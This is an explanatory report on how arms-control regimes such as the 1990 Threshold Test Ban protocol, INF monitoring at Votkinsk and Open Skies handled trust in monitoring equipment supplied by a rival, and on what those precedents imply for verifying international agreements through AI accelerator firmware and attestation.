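# Trusting monitoring equipment built by a rival: arms-control precedents for AI chips

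## Why equipment built by a rival is hard to trust

Arms-control verification means checking whether a state keeps to an agreement. Much of it depends on instruments, and one party usually has to rely on an instrument that the other built or could have altered. Under a 1990 protocol, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other bring measuring equipment to their nuclear test sites. Members of the Open Skies treaty flew cameras over one another's territory. Researchers now propose comparable checks for artificial intelligence (AI). Rival states, above all the United States and China, might agree to limit how they train or use their most powerful AI models. The evidence of compliance might come from accelerators, the specialised chips that do the computing, so a state could end up trusting a chip that its rival designed.

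In 2001, the United States was building a storage facility at Mayak, in Russia, for up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled Russian weapons, and it wanted confidence that the canisters going in held what Russia declared. A gamma-ray detector could provide that confidence, but it would also record the plutonium's isotopic composition, which Russia keeps secret. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) sets out an American–Russian plan to protect that secret, in which Russia would build the detectors itself and American inspectors would see little more than a "pass" or "fail" light. This left the Americans to worry that the light might show "pass" for some reason other than the canister's contents.

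### Host and monitoring party

In arms control, the host is the party on whose territory a measurement takes place, and the monitoring party is the one that checks the host's declarations. At Mayak, Russia was the host and the United States was the monitoring party. The host and the monitoring party need different assurances about the same device.

Authentication is the monitoring party's side of the work. In September 2000 the US Departments of Energy and Defense set up a joint task force on authentication. The task force defined it as the process by which the monitoring party gains "appropriate confidence" that what a monitoring system reports "accurately reflects the true state of the monitored item" (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001, *Authentication Procedures*). The monitoring party therefore checks whether the design is correct, whether the device matches the design, whether it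 works, and whether it contains a hidden feature that would pass material it ought to fail.

Certification is how the host assures itself that the equipment will not reveal secrets about the inspected item and that it meets the host's other requirements for running in its facility. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, includes safety among these requirements, because a host will not want an unfamiliar electrical device next to plutonium until its own engineers have looked at it.

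These are American usages, and other communities use the terms differently. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, uses "authentication" for data and "vulnerability assessment" for equipment. In the UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*, "equipment authentication" means approval by both parties. Computer engineers use "certificate" for an electronic statement used to verify a cryptographic key, not for a host's approval of a detector.

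MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, place the difficulty in satisfying the host and the monitoring party at the same time. Satisfying one alone is fairly easy, since a host that cared only about secrecy could lock the detector away, and a monitoring party that cared only about accuracy could take home the raw data. In the slides for their talk, MacArthur and colleagues use the question "Who gets it last?" to express the difficulty in practical terms.

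The order matters because a private examination can establish a device's condition only up to the moment the examiner hands it over. If the monitoring party takes the detector apart, finds no tampering and hands it back, the host can alter it before the measurement. If the host examines it and then leaves it alone with the inspectors, they can add a recorder or a transmitter. Both parties therefore want the last private examination, but only one can have it. When the inspected item is secret, the host gets it. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) states that the monitoring party "never has last private access" before a classified measurement. MacArthur and colleagues tried to get around this with a six-step procedure that combines joint design with a random choice among identical copies.

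The definitions look lopsided because the host demands total confidence that no secret will escape, while the monitoring party gets only "appropriate" confidence in the result. MacArthur and colleagues think the imbalance is smaller than it seems. Most such agreements are reciprocal, so a host that abuses its position today will be the monitoring party on a later visit, and either party can veto the design. These reasons are persuasive only if both parties want the agreement to work, and the paper sets aside the case where one side is not committed. A state planning to cheat with a rigged detector would want to accept the design and would have little reason to fear the return visit.

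### Who builds the equipment

What each side fears from a monitoring device depends on who supplies it. When the host builds it, as at Mayak, the host has little to fear from the hardware, but the monitoring party fears false readings. MacArthur and colleagues note that the monitoring party often has very limited opportunity to authenticate such a system. Geelhood and colleagues argue that if the monitoring party cannot establish that a host-built system is credible, it is only taking the host's word about the detector, when it could have taken the host's word about the canister without paying for any equipment.

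In most IAEA inspections, the inspecting side designs, builds and authenticates the instrument, and the host then gets an opportunity to certify it. When the monitoring party builds the device in this way, the host has to consider whether it also records things the agreement never mentioned. This concern led the United States to create a standing programme to examine the equipment foreign inspectors brought under the START nuclear treaty, Open Skies and chemical weapons agreements. According to the abstract of *Technical Equipment Inspection (TEI) Program* (1997), the programme was meant to give the United States confidence that the equipment matched the agreed protocols, was safe to operate and raised no serious national security concern.

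The parties can also build the device together, so that both know the design in detail and hold identical reference copies. This removes much of the suspicion about the design, but not the suspicion about the particular copy in the host's building. Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, proposed a variant in which different parties supply different modules of the device. They wrote that assuring both parties at once remained a challenge after some 30 years of research, and that programmable parts made it harder.

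Under Brotz's rule, the supplier, for purposes of trust, is whichever party last had sole control of the equipment. Even a commercial detector counts as host-built if the host bought it and stored it until the inspectors arrived.

### Four threats

Arms-control engineers have thought most about false readings. Their standard example is the "hidden switch", a covert feature that makes the device report a pass when it should report a fail. The trigger might be a radio signal or some combination of circumstances that only the builder knows. Inspectors can repeatedly test the detector with known radioactive sources and get the right answer every time, because the switch is off. Testing would expose it only if the host triggered it during the test. Kouzes and Fuller conclude that functional tests can find bad design, faulty assembly and breakage, but cannot reveal a selectively triggered feature.

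The host, in turn, worries that the device will be used to spy on it. The device may store what it measures, leak it by radio, sound or light, or encode it in an output that looks innocent. The usual protection is an information barrier, a combination of hardware and procedures that processes the secret measurement and releases only an agreed result. The barrier can also keep trigger signals out, which helps the monitoring party a little, but it hurts that party far more by hiding the data that would show whether the device's results are genuine.

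The literature on radiation detectors hardly mentions remote disabling, because a detector that stops working only stops an inspection, and both sides lose about equally. But owners need AI accelerators for other work, so a foreign power able to switch off a country's accelerators could damage its companies, its research and perhaps its armed forces. Some proposals for AI agreements deliberately include such a power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexHEG, a tamper-protected processor beside the AI chip that would verify or enforce agreed rules. The paper suggests that the processor could block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the same study, includes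 among its options a mutual veto that would let each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI computing. The veto is meant to give bargaining leverage to states that have fallen behind, but its use would affect the chips' owners in much the same way as a hostile shutdown.

The remaining threat is tampering after approval, which can introduce any of the other threats into a device that was sound when the parties examined it. Geelhood and colleagues single out software in programmable memory chips, which a host could modify to make the detector pass bad items on command. Kouzes and Fuller worry that a host could swap the software between inspectors' visits. Legitimate work raises the same doubt, so Kouzes and colleagues say the system must be authenticated again after any repair or upgrade. That rule is manageable for a detector that inspectors use a few times a year and seldom modify,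 but harder to apply to AI accelerators, which routinely receive new software.

### How an accelerator starts up

Besides the circuits that do the arithmetic, an accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 contains several small processors. These run firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. The factory writes a small part of the firmware into read-only memory, where nobody can edit it afterwards. An update can replace the rest.

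Secure boot controls which firmware a chip may run. It relies on a pair of mathematically linked numbers. The maker keeps one of them, the signing key, secret and uses it to compute a signature for each firmware release. The other number is public, and the chip can use it to check a signature but not to make one. If anyone changes even a single bit of the firmware, the signature no longer matches and the chip will not run the code. But whoever holds the signing key can produce new firmware that every chip of that model will run.

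Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how this works on the H100 from patents, public documents, open-source driver code and their own experiments. Startup runs roughly as follows:

1. A program in read-only memory checks the firmware of a small security processor. On some boards a separate chip checks it as well.
2. The driver, which is software on the server that contains the accelerator, sends the security processor a further piece of firmware with Nvidia's signature. The security processor verifies the signature and lets the code run.
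3. That code loads a larger body of firmware into the accelerator's memory, verifies it too, and starts it on the processor that controls the whole chip.

Engineers call this a chain of trust because each stage verifies the next. Nvidia typically ships the firmware for the later stages with its driver, so an operator who installs a new driver also gets new firmware.

Attestation gives an outsider evidence of what a device is running, which secure boot does not. The IETF's *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, an internet standards document, describes the task as determining whether a device "was launched with authentic software". The factory burns a unique secret key into each H100. At startup, the chip computes hashes of its firmware, which are short fingerprints that change if the code changes, and derives another key from its secret key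 and some of these hashes. It uses the derived key to sign a report containing 64 records, each with the hash of a component or setting. A remote computer can then check the signature and compare the hashes with expected values.

The checks depend on Nvidia, which supplies the expected values, owns the root certificate behind the certificates that vouch for the chip's key, and runs the service that reports whether it has since withdrawn any of them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that attestation on the newer Blackwell generation still chains to the manufacturer's root of trust. This arrangement is sensible for a bank that rents accelerators from a cloud company, because the bank's likely adversary is somebody with access to the server. Gu and colleagues list adversaries of that kind and do not include the chip's maker.

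Between rival states, the chip's maker may be the main suspect, and attestation then proves less. Attestation is what Brotz calls an exact comparison, a bit-for-bit check against a copy that somebody already trusts. It can show that a chip started with the firmware Nvidia published, but somebody has to study the code to determine whether that firmware contains a hidden switch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that firmware takes part in measuring itself, so a sophisticated malicious version might conceal its own presence, although attestation should still catch cruder attempts.

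Outsiders can study little of the code at present because most of the relevant firmware is closed. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers with its protections switched on, 1,042 fields still returned values. Nvidia publishes no full account of what the registers do, and the researchers asked it to explain why these fields need to stay readable. This contrasts sharply with arms-control practice. The Los Alamos slides rule out "black boxes" from either party and list "no secret keys" under that heading. An H100 has a secret key in its silicon and will not start unless a company has signed its firmware with another secret key.

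Jointly governed firmware would be code that no state can change alone. In the simplest version, the chip, which now checks for one signature, would accept an update only if all the participating states, or an agreed number of them, had signed it. Petrie and colleagues allow for something like this in flexHEG, where the power to set the rules could lie with anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. The scheme also needs rollback protection, which stops an operator from reinstalling an older version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a firmware update that would limit the chip to approved functions, with rollback protection to keep the limit in place. But joint signatures would cover only the replaceable code. The read-only memory, the secret key and the circuits would still come from one designer and one factory. Baker and colleagues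 point out that a state which distrusts the designer must check that the chip matches its published design, and then check the design for back doors.

### Which party is which

The host is the party that runs the AI chips, and the monitoring party is the rival that wants to know what they are computing. Which side supplied the equipment depends on who designed the chips. If American-designed accelerators are installed in a Chinese data centre, China is the host and the monitoring party's side has built the equipment. China then fears spying and remote shutdown, while the United States fears tampering because China controls the building.

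If the agreement is reciprocal and the same model of accelerator also runs in an American data centre, China would be the monitoring party there, the equipment would be host-built, and China would fear false readings. China would then hold both fears about a single design, and possibly about a single firmware file. When Chinese-designed accelerators, such as Huawei's, ran in China, the United States would be in the position it occupied at Mayak. If they ever ran in America, the United States would be in China's position as host of American accelerators.

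MacArthur and colleagues expected a host to behave because it would soon be the monitoring party. This argument from reciprocity changes when one country designs the chips for both sides. The two countries still swap the roles of host and monitoring party from one site to the next, but the same country is always the designer.

An accelerator also serves a different purpose from a detector. The detector at Mayak would only have measured plutonium, so its builders could keep it slow, simple and separate from what it checked. If an accelerator reports on its own use, it is both the source of the evidence and the equipment under inspection. Baker and colleagues regard this as a particular weakness of on-chip checks, because every change that makes the security features easier to trust may delay or slow a product that its maker sells on performance.

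## How the United States and Soviet Union inspected each other's test-monitoring equipment

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a simpler form of this problem at their nuclear test sites. The monitoring equipment did one job, was on site for a few weeks and had no part in the explosion it measured. The host country still had reason to fear it, because its cables would run about 11 metres from a nuclear weapon when the weapon exploded. In 1990 the two governments agreed on rules meant to let the host examine the equipment thoroughly but not sabotage the measurement.

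### The dispute over 150 kilotons

In July 1974 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, usually known as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. From 31 March 1976 it banned underground tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismologists' ability to measure yields had little influence on the limit. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, but the American negotiators raised the figure to 150 because the Secretary of Defense insisted.

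Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, although both said they would respect the limit. In the meantime the United States estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. Analysts measured the magnitude M of an explosion and then solved for its yield q in this equation:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

The constants A and B came from American explosions in Nevada and French explosions in the Sahara whose yields were known. The bias correction allows for differences in the rock. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the Soviet sites transmits them well, so a Soviet explosion looks larger than an American one of the same yield. The error could be large. For a 1965 American test in Alaska with an announced yield of 80 kilotons, the Nevada formula gave 300.

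American officials said the seismic method was uncertain by a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. When the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it. A scientific panel agreed the next year that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. Van der Vink and Paine attribute the US government's accusations of "likely" Soviet violations, made from 1981 to 1990, to this caution. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but no more than random error would produce if every test had been legal.

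Officials also misread the factor-of-two uncertainty. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, calculates that a 300-kiloton explosion has only one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and that two such explosions have one chance in 1,600 of both measuring that low. A state planning to cheat could not control the direction of the error, which might just as easily make its test look twice as large.

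President Ronald Reagan called for a renegotiation centered on an on-site technique called CORRTEX. Van der Vink and Paine saw this as partly a delaying tactic. CORRTEX requires long preparation beside an announced explosion, so it is useless for policing a complete test ban, which the administration did not want. Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and in their article they regretted the delay to a full ban, so they were not neutral. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment supported them on the technical question, concluding in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be much more accurate than well-calibrated seismic methods.

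### How a buried cable measures a bomb

CORRTEX stands for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. The host lowers its weapon down a hole several hundred metres deep. The monitoring party installs a coaxial cable in a second hole nearby, called the satellite hole, and runs it below the level of the weapon. The explosion sends a shock wave through the rock, and a larger explosion sends a faster one. The shock wave crushes the cable first at the point nearest the weapon and then further and further up.

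A recorder on the surface sends an electrical pulse down the cable every 10 to 90 microseconds, and the crushed end reflects each pulse. The round-trip time shows how much cable is left. Lamb puts the typical uncertainty at about 5 centimetres in the distance to the crushing point. If the cable hangs straight, Pythagoras's theorem gives the radius R of the shock wave at time t:

R(t) = √(d² + (L₀ − L(t))²)

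Here d is the sideways distance from the weapon to the cable, L₀ is the length of cable from the surface to the point that the shock wave crushes first, and L(t) is the length still intact at time t.

The analyst then needs a rule that turns radius into yield. The Reagan administration proposed a simple one from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. With R in metres, t in milliseconds and the yield W in kilotons, it is:

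R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

By this formula, the shock wave has travelled about 15.1 metres one millisecond after detonation in a test at the 150-kiloton limit, and about 15.9 metres in a 200-kiloton test. Lamb warns that a one-metre error in the distance between the weapon and the point where the cable is crushed shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Surveyors therefore have to know precisely where both holes run and how the cable lies in its hole.

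The formula also has no firm basis in theory. It fits only a short stretch of the shock wave's path, and only in the kinds of rock where the United States had experience, nearly all of them at the Nevada Test Site. Van der Vink and Paine give the example of Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite. Data from a 4.5-millisecond window gave yield estimates from 45 to 175 kilotons, averaging 110. A narrower window lowered the average to 60, but the analysts knew where to place it only from earlier tests in similar rock.

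If the weapon sits at one end of a long canister, energy rushes to the other end and can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. To get an accurate yield, the monitoring party therefore has to measure the canister, survey the holes and take samples of the rock, which is the kind of access that weapons laboratories are most reluctant to give.

The cable is also a risk to the host because it acts as an antenna. A nuclear explosion emits an electromagnetic pulse that reaches the recorder before the shock wave has crushed much cable, and CORRTEX uses the pulse's arrival to mark the start of the explosion. A fast enough recorder could also capture the pulse's shape, which depends on how the nuclear reactions developed and so can reveal something about the weapon's design. The Reagan administration maintained, in a passage that Lamb quotes, that its approach worked "without danger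 of compromising other sensitive information". That might be true of a recorder that did only what its builders said, but the host had to know whether the recorder in the trailer did anything more.

### The 1988 experiment

The two governments decided to try the competing methods on real explosions. At the Moscow summit at the end of May 1988, they signed an agreement on a Joint Verification Experiment, which called for one nuclear test in each country, each with a planned yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment*, a page from a history of cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories, describes the experiment as the first time the laboratories' scientists worked together.

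Soviet press reports translated in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1988), a US government publication, give the main dates for the preparations and the two explosions. American specialists were at work on the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, from April. An Antonov transport aircraft brought the Soviet measuring equipment to the United States on 14 June, and the American equipment reached Semipalatinsk in July. The first explosion, code-named Kearsarge, was in Nevada on 17 August. The second was at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, at a depth of 642 metres. The American sensors were in a satellite hole 10 to 15 metres from the weapon, and the recorders were in trailers about a kilometre away.

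Teams from both countries measured the shock wave at each site. The Americans used CORRTEX. The Soviet Union had its own hydrodynamic methods, and Lamb mentions one that reportedly used a row of switches that the shock wave destroyed in turn. Each side also estimated both yields from its own seismic stations, and the two countries exchanged data on five earlier explosions from each country to help calibrate the results. The chief American negotiator, Paul Robinson, put the cost to the United States at about $25 million. The Soviet share was estimated at 20 million roubles.

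The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans. According to van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX measured a yield of about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, exactly as planned. The Americans distrusted the seismic method, but its result showed them within the limit, while the result from their own method showed a violation. The State Department insisted that the test had respected the limit.

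If the true yield was 140 kilotons, CORRTEX overestimated it by between 11 and 16 per cent. That was within the accuracy of about 30 per cent that the administration had claimed. But CORRTEX should have performed best in Nevada, and for years the government had treated seismic readings above 150 kilotons as evidence of Soviet cheating.

The Soviet explosion would have been a better trial, because it took place in different rock from that on which the Americans had developed their formula. But the Soviet Union officially announced only that the yield was between 100 and 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine report that the US government refused to release the yield even though the Soviet Union had given permission. Outsiders could therefore compare the methods properly only for the Nevada explosion.

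Each host had the other side's recorders on its soil for weeks before the explosion. The participants later valued the personal contact most. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to meet American nuclear physicists, rather than any monitoring procedure. This contact helped the negotiators, but it did not show hosts what was inside the recorders. The negotiators dealt with that problem in a new protocol to the treaty, which the two presidents signed in June 1990.

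### Two sets, one choice

The 1990 protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* gave the monitoring country (the "Verifying Party") the right to measure the shock wave of any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, using equipment it had built and shipped in. Section VIII sets out how the host country (the "Testing Party") could examine that equipment.

Inspection began well before any particular test, in a stage the protocol calls familiarisation. The monitoring party gave at least 30 days' notice of a delivery. At least a week before the equipment arrived, it sent a complete inventory, operating instructions, technical specifications and circuit diagrams. The host could then inspect the equipment "and every component thereof". Within 45 days of receiving it, the host had to state in writing which items it approved and which characteristics of any component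 it rejected. It could reject them only on grounds of intrusiveness, safety, security or containment (keeping radioactive gas underground). The host returned the equipment by the fiftieth day, and the monitoring party could redesign a rejected item and submit it again.

American arms control calls this certification. It covered the design but did not assure the host that the equipment arriving for a real test would match the sample it had approved. The protocol therefore required the monitoring party to deliver two identical sets of the core CORRTEX equipment in sealed containers, at least 45 days before the cables were due to go into the ground. The core equipment consisted of the sensing cables, the recording stations, the devices that produced a timing signal and the command post.

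At the airport, the host chose one of the two sets of each type of equipment for use and added its own seals to that set's containers without opening them. Both parties then watched the removal of the monitoring party's seals from the other set, which the host took away for up to 30 days to examine with no foreigners present. The monitoring party did not know in advance which set the host would examine, so a rigged recorder had an even chance of being in it. The host had no private access to the set that would make the measurement.

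The rules for cables went further. While the monitoring party watched, the host opened both sets, mixed them, and divided the items at random into two new sets before choosing one. A builder who had prepared one clean set and one doctored set could not count on either staying together. The host could cut up to 150 metres of cable from the set it inspected, and could run non-destructive tests on the cables chosen for use to confirm that they were "identical in construction" to the ones it had taken apart.

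The parties paid this attention to cables partly for containment, since gas from the explosion can escape along them. They cut short lengths from the cables and sealed them in separate containers for pressure tests at the site. If the cables failed, the monitoring party could ask the host to supply replacements, but it would then have relied on cable built by the country whose bomb it was measuring.

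The host was then responsible for transporting the chosen set to the test site under both parties' seals. The monitoring party's staff could accompany the shipment and check their seals, and the staff had to receive the equipment at least 10 days before the cables went in. If the host's examination of the twin had found an item that differed from the approved design, the staff removed the corresponding item from the working set and both parties sealed it in storage. Section VIII provides no other penalty. However, the host did not have to delay its test if the monitoring party's equipment did not work, so a monitoring party caught with a rigged recorder risked losing its measurement.

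Once the recording stations and the command post reached the site, they came under the monitoring party's exclusive control. This reverses the usual order for secret measurements, in which the host has the last private access. The monitoring party could in principle have altered a recorder in the days before the explosion. Several rules limited the danger:

- Whenever the monitoring party's staff were away, both parties' seals closed the stations.
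- The staff had to announce any change to the approved wiring diagram, and the host had a day to object. If it objected, they went back to the approved version.
- Before the final rehearsal, and again before everyone withdrew from the area, up to two of the host's people could spend two hours in each recording station confirming the configuration. Everyone then left together.
- After the explosion, the host could keep the used equipment for another 30 days and examine it alone.

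The last of these mattered because it let the host open the same recorder that had made the measurement. By then the host could not prevent a false reading, but if it found a hidden function, it could still keep stolen data from leaving the country. Under the protocol, erasing the equipment's memory does not count as damaging it.

### When the host gets the only set

For less sensitive items, the monitoring party could save money and effort by sending only one set. These items included supporting equipment such as surveying tools and some of the surface cables, as well as everything used for seismic measurements and for inspecting the geology around the weapon. The monitoring party could make the seismic measurements at three designated stations in the host's country.

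| | Two identical sets | One set |
|---|---|---|
| Where the rules allow it | Compulsory for the core CORRTEX equipment, optional for the rest | Any equipment outside that core |
| What the host examines alone before use | The twin, for up to 30 days | The working set, for up to 30 days |
| Who could alter the working set unseen on the way to the site | Neither party, if the seals hold | The host |
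| The monitoring party's check on delivery | Inspection of its own seals | A written statement that the equipment works, or a report of damage |

A statement that the equipment works is a weak safeguard, because the equipment could still contain a hidden switch. In effect, the monitoring party gave up much of its authentication in return for a smaller shipment. This was more reasonable for a seismometer than for a CORRTEX recorder, because the host had less to fear from a seismometer at a distant station, and the monitoring party could compare its readings with those from stations abroad. The monitoring party's staff could also install tamper detectors at the station and secure the rooms with their own seals.

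The two-set rule had a similar gap when the monitoring party stored its equipment in the host's country for a later test. The host could not inspect the equipment again until after its next use, but it would already have spent up to 30 days alone with it after the previous test. A monitoring party that did this to save on shipping would be using recorders that the host had handled in private.

### The host's hand on the switch

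Inspecting a duplicate cannot rule out every problem with the recorder in use, and the electromagnetic pulse would reach that recorder however carefully the duplicate was inspected. Section V of the protocol addressed the pulse by placing a host-supplied device in the monitoring party's measuring chain.

This "anti-intrusiveness device" interrupted any signal unrelated to measuring the yield. The host provided the devices, which were of types both parties had approved. While the host watched, the monitoring party's staff installed one in every cable between a satellite hole and a recording station. Until the final rehearsal, either party could test the devices, but neither could touch one unless the other party was present. When everyone left the area before the explosion, the host took sole control of triggering them.

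That arrangement protected the host's secrets, but it also let the host spoil a measurement by cutting off the signal for too long. The protocol therefore prohibited the devices from interfering with the data needed to determine the yield. It also let the monitoring party record how long each interruption lasted, so the host could still spoil a measurement but would find it hard to do so unnoticed.

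The monitoring party also needed to know when the explosion began. A separate unit, the trigger conditioner, used the pulse from one or two of the cables to produce a timing signal. Both parties had to approve its type, and the host could monitor and record its output. If the monitoring party asked, the host also had to supply an electrical pulse marking the moment of detonation to within a microsecond. Together, these devices worked much like an information barrier, because the monitoring party learned when the pulse came and the host could withhold other information.

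At least ten days before the cables went in, the monitoring party had to explain its recording format and give the host the computer program needed to read it. After the explosion, staff from both parties entered the recording station together. The monitoring party recovered the recordings and made two identical copies of the data. The host picked one, and the monitoring party kept only the other copy.

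The host held the same data as its rival, so it could take its time searching them for anything beyond the shock wave. The host could also choose which copy to keep, which discouraged the monitoring party from hiding extra material in one of them. The monitoring party could still hide something in both, but the host would then have the evidence. The rules for photographs were stricter. The host's staff took them at the monitoring party's request, and the monitoring party judged whether they showed what it needed.

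### How far the rules were used

On-site shock-wave measurement had an older legal basis in the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), which covered explosions outside the weapons test sites, for work such as excavation, and limited each one to 150 kilotons. According to Lamb, the treaty's original protocol already allowed hydrodynamic measurements when a group of explosions had a planned total above 150 kilotons. The two governments also replaced that protocol in 1990, and the new version extended the right to single explosions above 50 kilotons. By then it had little to govern, because the United States had carried out its last peaceful explosion in 1973 and the Soviet programme had effectively ended in 1988.

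The monitoring rules for weapons tests also took effect too late for any American team to measure a Soviet or Russian explosion under the protocol. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, and the monitoring rights applied only to tests at least 200 days after that, from the end of June 1991. The Soviet Union had already carried out its last test on 24 October 1990, at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. President Mikhail Gorbachev announced a moratorium in October 1991, and Russia continued it.

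The United States went on testing in Nevada until Congress imposed a moratorium in September 1992, so only American tests could have put the rules into practice. The negotiators had planned for both sides to get much more experience, and had included a right to measure two smaller tests a year during the first five years if the host carried out too few large ones. The protocol is strong evidence of what two hostile states would accept on paper for equipment beside their most secret devices, but much weaker evidence that the procedure would expose a determined cheat. The 1988 experiment does not supply that evidence either, because both governments wanted it to succeed.

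A new component could wait 45 days for the host's verdict, whereas firmware patches are often urgent.

### CargoScan and equipment that stays

The recorders at a test site were used for one explosion and could then be removed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required equipment that would stay in place for years. The treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. It did not limit the longer-range SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the SS-20. Inspectors had to tell the two apart without learning too much about the SS-25.

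Inspectors could use portable radiation detectors at former SS-20 bases. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so a neutron count taken outside a closed missile canister could tell the two missiles apart while revealing little else. The inspectors brought the detectors for a visit, much as the CORRTEX teams brought their recorders for a test.

The factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, needed more permanent monitoring because it had assembled SS-20s and was still producing SS-25s, which left the plant in closed canisters. From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside its gate, and the treaty allowed the monitoring to continue for 13 years. The Americans installed CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough to examine a missile inside its canister on a railway car. Soviet inspectors had a matching post outside a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah.

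CargoScan, the American X-ray machine at Votkinsk, could show that a missile was not an SS-20, but any image might also reveal details of the SS-25. The host had less protection than at a test site, where it could take the used recorder apart after a single measurement. CargoScan would examine one missile after another, so the Soviet Union depended on operating rules limiting what each image could show. When the machine was ready in early 1990, Soviet officials argued that some of those rules were still unsettled. In March they sent missiles out of the plant without letting the inspectors X-ray them, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty.

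The two governments then settled the remaining procedures, and CargoScan went into regular use. The inspections had broken down over what CargoScan would reveal when working as designed, not over a covert function in the machine. The factory kept shipping missiles during the dispute.

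## How Open Skies states certified each other's cameras

The dispute over CargoScan was about how much its images could show. The Treaty on Open Skies set a limit on this in advance. Its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph what they choose, but their cameras may not distinguish objects less than 30 centimetres apart. Before a new type of aircraft made its first observation flight, experts from other member states examined it and watched a test of it.

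These rules were also used far more than the 1990 protocol for nuclear tests. By February 2016 the members had carried out more than 1,200 flights, according to a US State Department spokesperson quoted by UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency.

### Any site, but only so much detail

In 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air, but the Soviet Union refused. President George Bush revived the idea in 1989 for all members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and 26 states signed the Open Skies treaty in Helsinki in March 1992. It did not enter into force until January 2002. Spitzer (2019), in *Cooperative transparency*, attributes the delay mainly to a deadlock between President Boris Yeltsin and the Russian parliament, and partly to the Russian military's fear of espionage. Membership eventually reached 34.

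Each state had to accept a yearly quota of flights over its territory and could make no more flights over other states than it accepted. The United States had a quota of 42, and Russia and Belarus shared a quota of 42. The monitoring party could photograph any point in the host's territory, including military bases. It gave 72 hours' notice of its arrival and presented its route at least 24 hours before take-off. This gave the host time to cover sensitive equipment but little time to hide something as large as an airfield.

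The main text, which the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) reproduces, permits four kinds of sensor and sets a limit on the ground resolution of each:

- 30 centimetres for optical cameras
- 30 centimetres for video cameras
- 50 centimetres for infrared line scanners, which record heat
- 3 metres for sideways-looking radar

Ground resolution here means the smallest distance between two objects that an image shows as separate. The negotiators wanted images good enough to identify major weapon systems reliably but too coarse for detailed analysis (Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues, *Open Skies*, 2004). In Spitzer's example, a tank is recognisable at 30 centimetres but its antenna is not.

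The limit on image resolution protected the host's secrets, so the treaty needed no information barrier and the monitoring party took home actual photographs. These are much easier to authenticate than a pass or fail light, because an analyst can compare them with maps, satellite images and photographs from earlier flights.

The treaty also requires every sensor to be commercially available to all members, so a suspicious state could buy the same model and take it apart at home. However, it still couldn't be certain that the sensor on the aircraft was identical.

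### Certification step by step

Certification under Open Skies requires approval from every state that takes part in the examination, not just from a host that the aircraft will fly over. The annexes in NTI's *Open Skies* set out the procedure.

The aircraft's owner first declared the sensors on board. For each camera, it gave the model, the field of view, the exposure times, the filters, and the focal length and resolving power of every lens. For sensors that did not use film, it also gave the storage capacity, data rate and file format. It then announced a seven-day certification period at least 60 days ahead. Any member could send up to four people, and the total was normally limited to 40. At least two weeks before certification began, the owner sent the participants photographs of each sensor, operating instructions and a description of every part.

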